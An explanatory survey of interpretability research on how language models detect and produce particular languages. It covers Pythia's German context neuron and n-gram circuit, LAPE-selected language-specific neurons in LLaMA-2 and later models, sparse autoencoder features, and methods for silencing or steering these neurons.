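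The quantization hypothesis, which Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023, holds that a model's abilities consist of discrete parts, each learned in a short burst. On this view, large models improve smoothly because many of these small bursts occur at different times. The contextual n-gram circuit doesn't fit this well, because it formed over tens of thousands of steps and its formation brought no clear drop in the loss.

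The hypothesis can be defended in two ways. First, the published curves combine many texts and trigrams, so a smooth curve could still consist of small jumps, each for a single trigram. Second, the hypothesis is about gaining abilities, whereas the model could already continue the trigrams and only changed how it did so. Quirke and colleagues make a point similar to the second, suggesting that rearranging existing mechanisms may follow a different course from learning that lowers the loss directly. They do not claim to have refuted the hypothesis.

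The early jump is not clear evidence for the hypothesis either. Around checkpoint 10, the model improved rapidly at English, German and the trigrams at the same time. Pythia's training begins with a warm-up, during which the learning rate rises linearly to its full value. The learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights, so larger steps might explain the general improvement. The jump also falls in a stretch with few checkpoints, with none between steps 512 and 1,000. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) places early changes in Pythia's output matrix near step 1,000, so the reorganisation at this time was not confined to language detection.

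Changing the warm-up and checking whether the jump shifts to a different step could separate the explanations. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) describes versions of Pythia 14M and 70M trained for this kind of test, with a warm-up of 14,300 steps, a tenth of the full run. If the warm-up sets the timing, German detection and the trigrams should appear later in these versions.

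### Why connect the parts at all?

It is puzzling that the circuit forms if the trigram loss hardly improves. Quirke and colleagues speculate that the circuit reduces interference. N-grams, like word pairs, probably share neurons, so text in another language could partly activate the neurons for a German trigram and add noise to the prediction. Requiring the German neuron to be active as well would prevent this. Gurnee and colleagues imagined neurons shared between Python code and romance novels, which would rely on context in the same way.

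This explanation would also account for the flat trigram loss, because the benefit would appear in text where the trigram neurons should stay inactive, and the trigram dataset contains no such text. The team did not test the idea. One test would be to run the model on English text and patch the later layers so that they receive a high German activation, while keeping the neuron's direct contribution at its normal level. If the German neuron protects against interference, trigram neurons should start to activate on the English text, and the loss should rise.

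### How attention can supply the context

Quirke and colleagues explain what happens after the German neuron activates, but not how it collects evidence from the preceding text. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) explains how neurons in the first layer of OpenAI's GPT-2 Small (2019) do this. GPT-2 runs attention before the MLP in each layer, so its first MLP, unlike Pythia's, can respond to surrounding words.

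An attention head takes a weighted average over earlier tokens. In Gibson's approximation, the weight on token $x_i$ is proportional to $p_i\,q(x_i)$, where $p_i$ depends on position and $q(x_i)$ on the token. The head divides by the sum of these products so that the weights add up to 1. Because this sum depends on the whole text, each token's contribution normally can't be calculated separately.

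Six heads in the first layer spread their attention widely and depend only weakly on which tokens they attend to. For such heads the sum is an average over many words, and it stays nearly constant within one kind of text. The random variation depends on $\sum p_i^2$, which is 0.01 if the attention covers 100 tokens evenly and 0.25 if it covers only four. Gibson therefore measured the sums once, on a single calibration text, and treated them as fixed. The combined input from the six heads to neuron $j$ then becomes a simple tally:

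$$\sum_i p_i\, c_j(x_i)$$

Here $c_j(x_i)$ is how much token $x_i$ contributes to neuron $j$, and one can calculate it for the whole vocabulary without running the model on a large corpus.

Neuron 704, for example, receives positive contributions from "favour", "centre" and "NHS" and negative ones from "color", "center" and "baseball". It activates on Commonwealth English, though it did not activate on the calibration text. Across 1,000 web texts, the median correlation between the tally and the heads' true contribution was 0.95. The approximation is worse for texts such as the Bible or program code, which have an unusual share of very common words.

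A German neuron could work in the same way, with each German word adding a little evidence. This would produce the graded confidence that Gurnee and colleagues expected of context features. It is unknown whether L3N669 does this. Pythia encodes position by rotating the vectors that attention compares, so a head's preference for one token over another may change with position. Gibson left out models that encode position this way after a preliminary look at Pythia. The two studies also selected neurons differently. Gibson chose neurons that respond strongly to these six heads, while Quirke and colleagues chose neurons that separate two languages.

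### Neurons that persist and neurons that give way

Later work on GPT-2 seems at first to contradict the rapid loss of German neurons. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five models trained from different random starting points and found that 1–5% of neurons were universal, meaning that the other models had close counterparts that activated on the same inputs. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, looked for such neurons at 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 training steps and found that over 80% persisted from one stage to the next.

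The two results concern different stages of training and different neurons. Most of the German neurons had disappeared by about step 5,000, long before the first stage in the GPT-2 comparison. A neuron could be included in the group of 229 if it detected German at a single checkpoint of a single run, whereas a universal neuron can respond to anything but must recur across training runs. Many detectors may form early, with few surviving and those remaining stable, but neither study followed the same neurons through both periods.

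Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, found that early in training, BLOOM, a family of multilingual models, had separate neurons for the same concept in different languages, and that neurons shared across languages gradually replaced them. L3N669 instead became more important as a detector of German. The two findings may be compatible, because the BLOOM study selected neurons by how well they detect a concept, while the Pythia study selected them by how well they detect a language. A model could share its concept neurons across languages and still need a German neuron to choose the right words.

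## Language-specific neurons in multilingual models

The researchers who studied Pythia looked for single neurons that recognise a language. Others have looked for the neurons a multilingual model needs for each language, and they typically find thousands. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) introduced the standard method in *Language-Specific Neurons*, scoring every neuron in several models by how unevenly it activates across languages.

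### How LAPE selects neurons

The score is the language activation probability entropy, or LAPE. For each neuron, one first measures the share of tokens in language $k$ on which its activation $a$ is above zero, then divides each share by the total over all languages:

$$p_k = P(a > 0 \mid \text{language } k), \qquad q_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_m p_m}$$

The score is the entropy of the resulting distribution:

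$$\text{LAPE} = -\sum_k q_k \ln q_k$$

Suppose a neuron is active on 60% of French tokens and on 2% of tokens in each of English and Chinese. Dividing these rates by their sum, 0.64, gives normalised values of 0.9375, 0.03125 and 0.03125, whose entropy is about 0.28. A neuron that is equally active in all three languages scores $\ln 3$, or about 1.10. Low scores therefore indicate neurons active mainly in one or two languages.

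Normalising discards information about how often a neuron is active overall. A neuron with activation probabilities of 0.006, 0.0002 and 0.0002 also scores 0.28, although it is almost never active. Tang and colleagues therefore require a neuron's activation probability to exceed a threshold in at least one language. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities, which is 0.515 in LLaMA-2 70B, a 2023 model from Meta. A neuron in that model must therefore be active on more than half the tokens in at least one language to qualify. Each qualifying neuron is assigned to every language in which it passes the threshold.

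LLaMA-2 also differs from Pythia in having gated MLPs. These compute a second vector from the same input and multiply it entry by entry with the output of the nonlinearity. LAPE uses the nonlinearity's output before this multiplication.

### Silencing French in LLaMA-2

Tang and colleagues ran Wikipedia text in English, Chinese, French, Spanish, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Japanese through the model, using 100 million tokens per language. They chose to keep the lowest-scoring 1% of its 2.29 million neurons, so the total of about 23,000 reflects their cutoff. French had 6,082 of these neurons and the other non-English languages had between 4,980 and 6,154 each, but English had only 836.

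The team tested what the neurons do by setting the activations of one language's neurons to zero and having the model answer open-ended questions in six languages. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 10.

| Language of the questions | Nothing silenced | Random neurons silenced | French neurons silenced | Spanish neurons silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 4.19 | 4.22 | 2.50 | 2.57 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 3.35 | 2.29 | 2.01 |
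| Chinese | 4.30 | 4.18 | 3.69 | 3.51 |
| Japanese | 2.86 | 2.99 | 2.76 | 2.56 |
| Vietnamese | 3.70 | 3.53 | 3.01 | 3.14 |
| Indonesian | 4.16 | 4.42 | 3.59 | 3.34 |

Silencing the French neurons cut the French score from 4.19 to 2.50 and the Spanish score from 3.51 to 2.29. Silencing the Spanish neurons hurt French almost as much as silencing the French ones did. Doing the same to random neurons had little effect, so the selection clearly matters, but the sets are much less separate than the name "language-specific" suggests. The Chinese and Japanese sets share about a quarter of their neurons, which Tang and colleagues attribute to the languages' shared characters.

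LAPE uses a looser definition of a language-specific neuron than the usual idea of a context neuron. Gurnee and colleagues examined a single French neuron token by token, while LAPE selects thousands of neurons by how often they are active, regardless of how strongly. A neuron it selects for French may be inactive on nearly half of all French tokens. Tang and colleagues did not test whether any of the selected neurons was monosemantic. A "French" neuron could also activate on Portuguese or Python code, which were not in the comparison, or respond partly to topic, since the French and Japanese Wikipedias are not translations of each other.

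### First layers, last layers or the middle

Pythia's context neurons are mostly in the middle layers, whereas language-specific neurons in LLaMA-2 70B cluster near both ends of the network. The second of its 80 layers has about 7,000, layers 5 to 47 have about 100 each, and the last four have more than 1,000 each.

Tang and colleagues suggest that the early layers convert each language into a shared representation and the late layers convert the result back into words of the right language. To support this, they ran translations of the same texts through the model and compared their average vectors at each layer. The similarity between languages rose quickly in the early layers, peaked, and then declined, roughly the reverse of the pattern in the neuron counts. This is a correlation, and they did not test whether silencing the neurons changes the similarity.

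Their own results for BLOOM complicate the explanation. In the 7.1-billion-parameter version, 587 of the 680 French neurons are in the last five of 30 layers, and the first eight layers have none. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Language Arithmetics*, found a similar pattern across 21 languages in newer models, including Llama 3.1 8B, where most of the neurons are in layers 17 to 28. They suggest that differences in architecture or training data may explain why the early cluster is missing.

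Neither gated MLPs nor a high share of English training data explains well why LLaMA-2 has an early cluster of language-specific neurons. English makes up about 90% of LLaMA-2's training data and a third of BLOOM's, and BLOOM lacks the cluster, which might suggest that English-heavy models need more early conversion. But Llama 3.1 also lacks the cluster, even though it has gated MLPs and only about 5% of its training data is non-English.

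The late cluster is easier to explain. Gurgurov and colleagues applied Llama 3.1's final output step to its intermediate layers, a technique called the logit lens, and found that words in the target language appear mainly in layers 25 to 30. Neurons that help choose those words would be most useful around those layers, though this too is only a correlation.

The contrast with Pythia may arise partly because the Pythia studies highlighted the best individual detectors, while LAPE counts every neuron that passes a cut-off. Even the sparse middle layers of LLaMA-2 70B have about 100 language-specific neurons each, enough to include a few context neurons for every language. Both patterns could therefore occur in the same model. Running LAPE on Pythia would be a straightforward way to test this conjecture.

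### Switching the output language

LLaMA-2 often answers questions in the wrong language. Tang and colleagues raised the neurons specific to the desired language to their average activation in that language. This increased the share of Indonesian questions answered in Indonesian from 40% to 99%, and the share of French questions answered in French from 73% to 90%. Quality scores mostly rose slightly.

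Gurgurov and colleagues tried the harder task of making the model answer in a different language from the question. They silenced the neurons for the question's language and added the target language's average activations to the current ones, instead of replacing them, to preserve more of the context. On Llama 3.1 8B, this worked 55.4% of the time with the lowest-scoring 5% of neurons and 42.3% with the lowest 1%. Replacing the activations never worked more than 43% of the time.

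These rates come from six simple questions, such as "What is your name?", translated into 21 languages. A classifier judged only the language of each answer, and Gurgurov and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine fluency closely. Switching worked best for languages common in the training data. When the researchers silenced the English neurons and asked questions in English, the model sometimes answered in Spanish, French or Russian.

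Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, report an average success rate of over 90%, but on a much easier test. They counted a success whenever amplifying the neurons made the answer in the target language more probable relative to the same answer in the original language, even if the model produced no text in the target language.

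### Little help with tasks

If these neurons give a model its ability in a language, activating them might help it in languages it handles poorly. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*. They trained the models on English examples of a task, then tested them in other languages while fixing the target language's neurons at values such as their average or 90th percentile.

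On XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the largest gain for Vietnamese, Hindi or Urdu was 0.6 percentage points, and many interventions lowered accuracy. Results on XQuAD, a question-answering test, varied far more. Setting the Chinese LAPE neurons in Llama 3.1 to their average values cut the share of exactly correct answers from 56% to 10%, while the same intervention on neurons chosen by another method raised it to 61%. Fine-tuning only the language-specific neurons worked no better than fine-tuning random ones. Mondal and colleagues suspect that the neurons are polysemantic and that overwriting them destroys information needed for the task, but they did not test this directly.

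Gurgurov and colleagues dispute the negative result. Their additive method often brought modest gains in translation and question answering, mainly when they activated neurons for the target language or a related one. However, they had not trained their models on the tasks first, so some of the gains may have come from the models answering in the right language more often rather than from better transfer.

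Rahmanisa and colleagues amplified language-specific neurons in six models on three tests of reasoning and knowledge. Amplifying the neurons for the test's own language raised average accuracy in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and test, by at most 1.3 points. Amplifying another language's neurons lowered it in 17 of the 18, by up to 7.2 points. Activating these neurons is thus a fairly good way to steer which language a model uses, but it does little to transfer skills from one language to another.

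### Language or spelling?

A neuron that represents Hindi as a language should respond to Hindi in any script. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* by converting text from its native script into Latin letters, which leaves the words and their order unchanged. They ran LAPE separately on each version and compared the neurons it selected, mainly in Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B.

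Native and romanised Hindi activated largely separate sets of neurons. Even removing the accent marks from the romanised text changed many of the selected neurons. Across languages, the Jaccard similarity between the native and romanised sets (the number of shared neurons divided by the number that appear in either set) was typically below 0.3. Two sets of equal size with a similarity of 0.3 share 46% of their members, so a score just below 0.3 still allows considerable overlap. The sets for romanised text and English, however, had almost no overlap.

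The alphabet alone can't explain language-specific neurons. Romanised Hindi and English use the same letters but share almost none of these neurons, and French and Indonesian, which also use Latin letters, each have thousands of their own in LLaMA-2. The neurons may instead respond to familiar word fragments and spellings, which change completely when Hindi is written in Latin letters.

Low overlap is expected in the first layers because the tokens differ, but the overlap stayed low throughout the network, peaking at about 0.3 around layer 9 of Llama 3.2 1B. It was also low in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, which translate romanised text reasonably well, so failure to understand the text does not fully explain the low overlap.

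One weakness of the design is that LAPE picks the lowest-scoring neurons in each run, so a Hindi neuron can drop out of the selection while still responding to romanised Hindi. Measuring the original Hindi neurons' activations on the romanised text would show how often this happens.

Shuffling the words within each sentence had much less effect. For languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Korean, the similarity between the sets of neurons selected on original and shuffled text was often above 0.7, which for sets of equal size means they share more than 80% of their neurons. This fits Gibson's account of context neurons in GPT-2, in which each word adds a little evidence, largely regardless of order. The neurons selected on both kinds of text also had a larger effect on the model's predictions. Silencing them multiplied Hindi perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) by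 2.79, compared with 1.08 for neurons selected only on normally ordered text.

### Sparse autoencoder features for languages

Verma and colleagues found that sparse autoencoder features were no better than neurons at separating language from spelling. In Llama 3.2 1B, the features for native and romanised text overlapped little in every layer, whereas the overlap between neurons rose modestly in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the overlap rose in the middle layers for both features and neurons, but the two versions of the text never came close to sharing one set of either. Shuffling changed the features more than the neurons for several languages in Latin script, perhaps because some features depend on neighbouring words.

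Sparse autoencoder features do have advantages as language detectors. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) adapted LAPE to the roughly two million autoencoder features of Llama 3.2 1B. They kept a feature only if it was active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of examples in one language, and less than half as often in every other language. This left 540 features, mostly in the middle and late layers.

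Counting the active features for each language identified a text's language almost as well as fastText, a standard classifier. The same method worked poorly with LAPE neurons in this model, although in Gemma 2 features and neurons gave broadly similar results. Suppressing the features also harmed performance in other languages less than suppressing neurons did.

Even under these strict criteria, some features respond to more than one language. One "Turkish" feature also activates on verb endings in Romance languages, and a "Japanese" one activates strongly on pieces of Bulgarian words. Some features are narrower than their labels. Of two English features, one responds to conversation and storytelling and the other to formal or factual writing.

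### Selecting neurons by their effect

Because activity alone does not show that the model uses a neuron, Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, select neurons by estimated contribution instead. Their method starts from the model's output score and distributes it backwards through the layers, keeping the total constant, so that each neuron receives a relevance value for each text. For every neuron and language, they then calculate the kurtosis of these values $R$, which have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

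$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(R-\mu)^4]}{\sigma^4}$$

CRANE selects neurons with high kurtosis in the target language and low kurtosis in the others. Kurtosis is high when most values lie close together and a few lie far out. This makes it an odd criterion for language, because a neuron that contributed steadily to every French text would have low kurtosis, and CRANE could miss it.

Le and Li set the selected neurons to zero in LLaMA-2 7B and tested the model in English, Chinese and Vietnamese. Zeroing CRANE's Vietnamese set reduced accuracy on a Vietnamese reading test from 37.2% to 22.3%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Zeroing the LAPE set raised accuracy slightly, to 38.3%. But zeroing CRANE's Vietnamese set also reduced accuracy on the English test, from 45.8% to 35.2%.

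CRANE did worse on Chinese. Silencing its Chinese neurons lowered the Chinese score by 1.6 points, while silencing an equal number of random neurons lowered it by 3.1. Silencing CRANE's Chinese neurons also hurt Vietnamese more than Chinese. On the study's combined score, random neurons also beat LAPE in every comparison on the base model, partly because that score increases with the total damage to the target language. The tests cover only three languages and one model family, so they support the general idea of selecting neurons by their effect more than they support CRANE's particular rule.

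*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) still selects neurons by their activations but uses the full range of activation values. Suppose a neuron's activation is around 2 on French text and around 0.5 in six other languages. Because it is above zero in every language, it gets the highest possible LAPE score, $\ln 7$ (about 1.95). LAPE therefore rejects it, even though its activation perfectly separates French from the other six.

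The newer method builds a histogram of each neuron's activations in each language and measures how much the histograms overlap. It then splits the languages into the two groups whose histograms overlap least, and assigns the neuron to the smaller group if the overlap is low enough. A neuron can therefore belong to one language or several.

In Llama 3.1 8B, this method selected 2,972 single-language neurons, compared with 4,587 for LAPE. To test them, the researchers replaced each neuron's activation with its average over the other languages, much as Quirke and colleagues did with the German neuron. The loss on the target language rose 4.9 times as much per neuron as with LAPE on Wikipedia text, and 5.4 times as much on FLORES+, a set of translated sentences. Shifting random neurons by a comparable amount had only about 1% of the effect, so the size of the shift does not explain the result.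 On a reading test, accuracy in the target language fell by 4.9 points, compared with 2.8 for LAPE, with almost no change in other languages.

Chinese was the exception, because ablating its single-language neurons had almost no effect. The method had assigned most Chinese neurons to groups shared with other languages, especially one with Japanese, and ablating that group strongly affected both languages.

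LAPE may have found so few English neurons in LLaMA-2 because it counts negative activations as inactive. In the two models examined with the newer method, 63–72% of the English neurons have a negative average activation on English text. The nonlinearity in these models lets small negative values through, and they still affect the output. Tang and colleagues had speculated instead that the dominant language requires fewer neurons of its own.

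Changing these negative neurons switched Llama 3.1's output from English to another language in about 75% of cases, while changing LAPE's English neurons did so in only 1%. LAPE's neurons worked better for switching into English, at 97% against 71%. The study covers only seven languages and only models with gated MLPs, so it is unknown whether ungated models like Pythia have such neurons.
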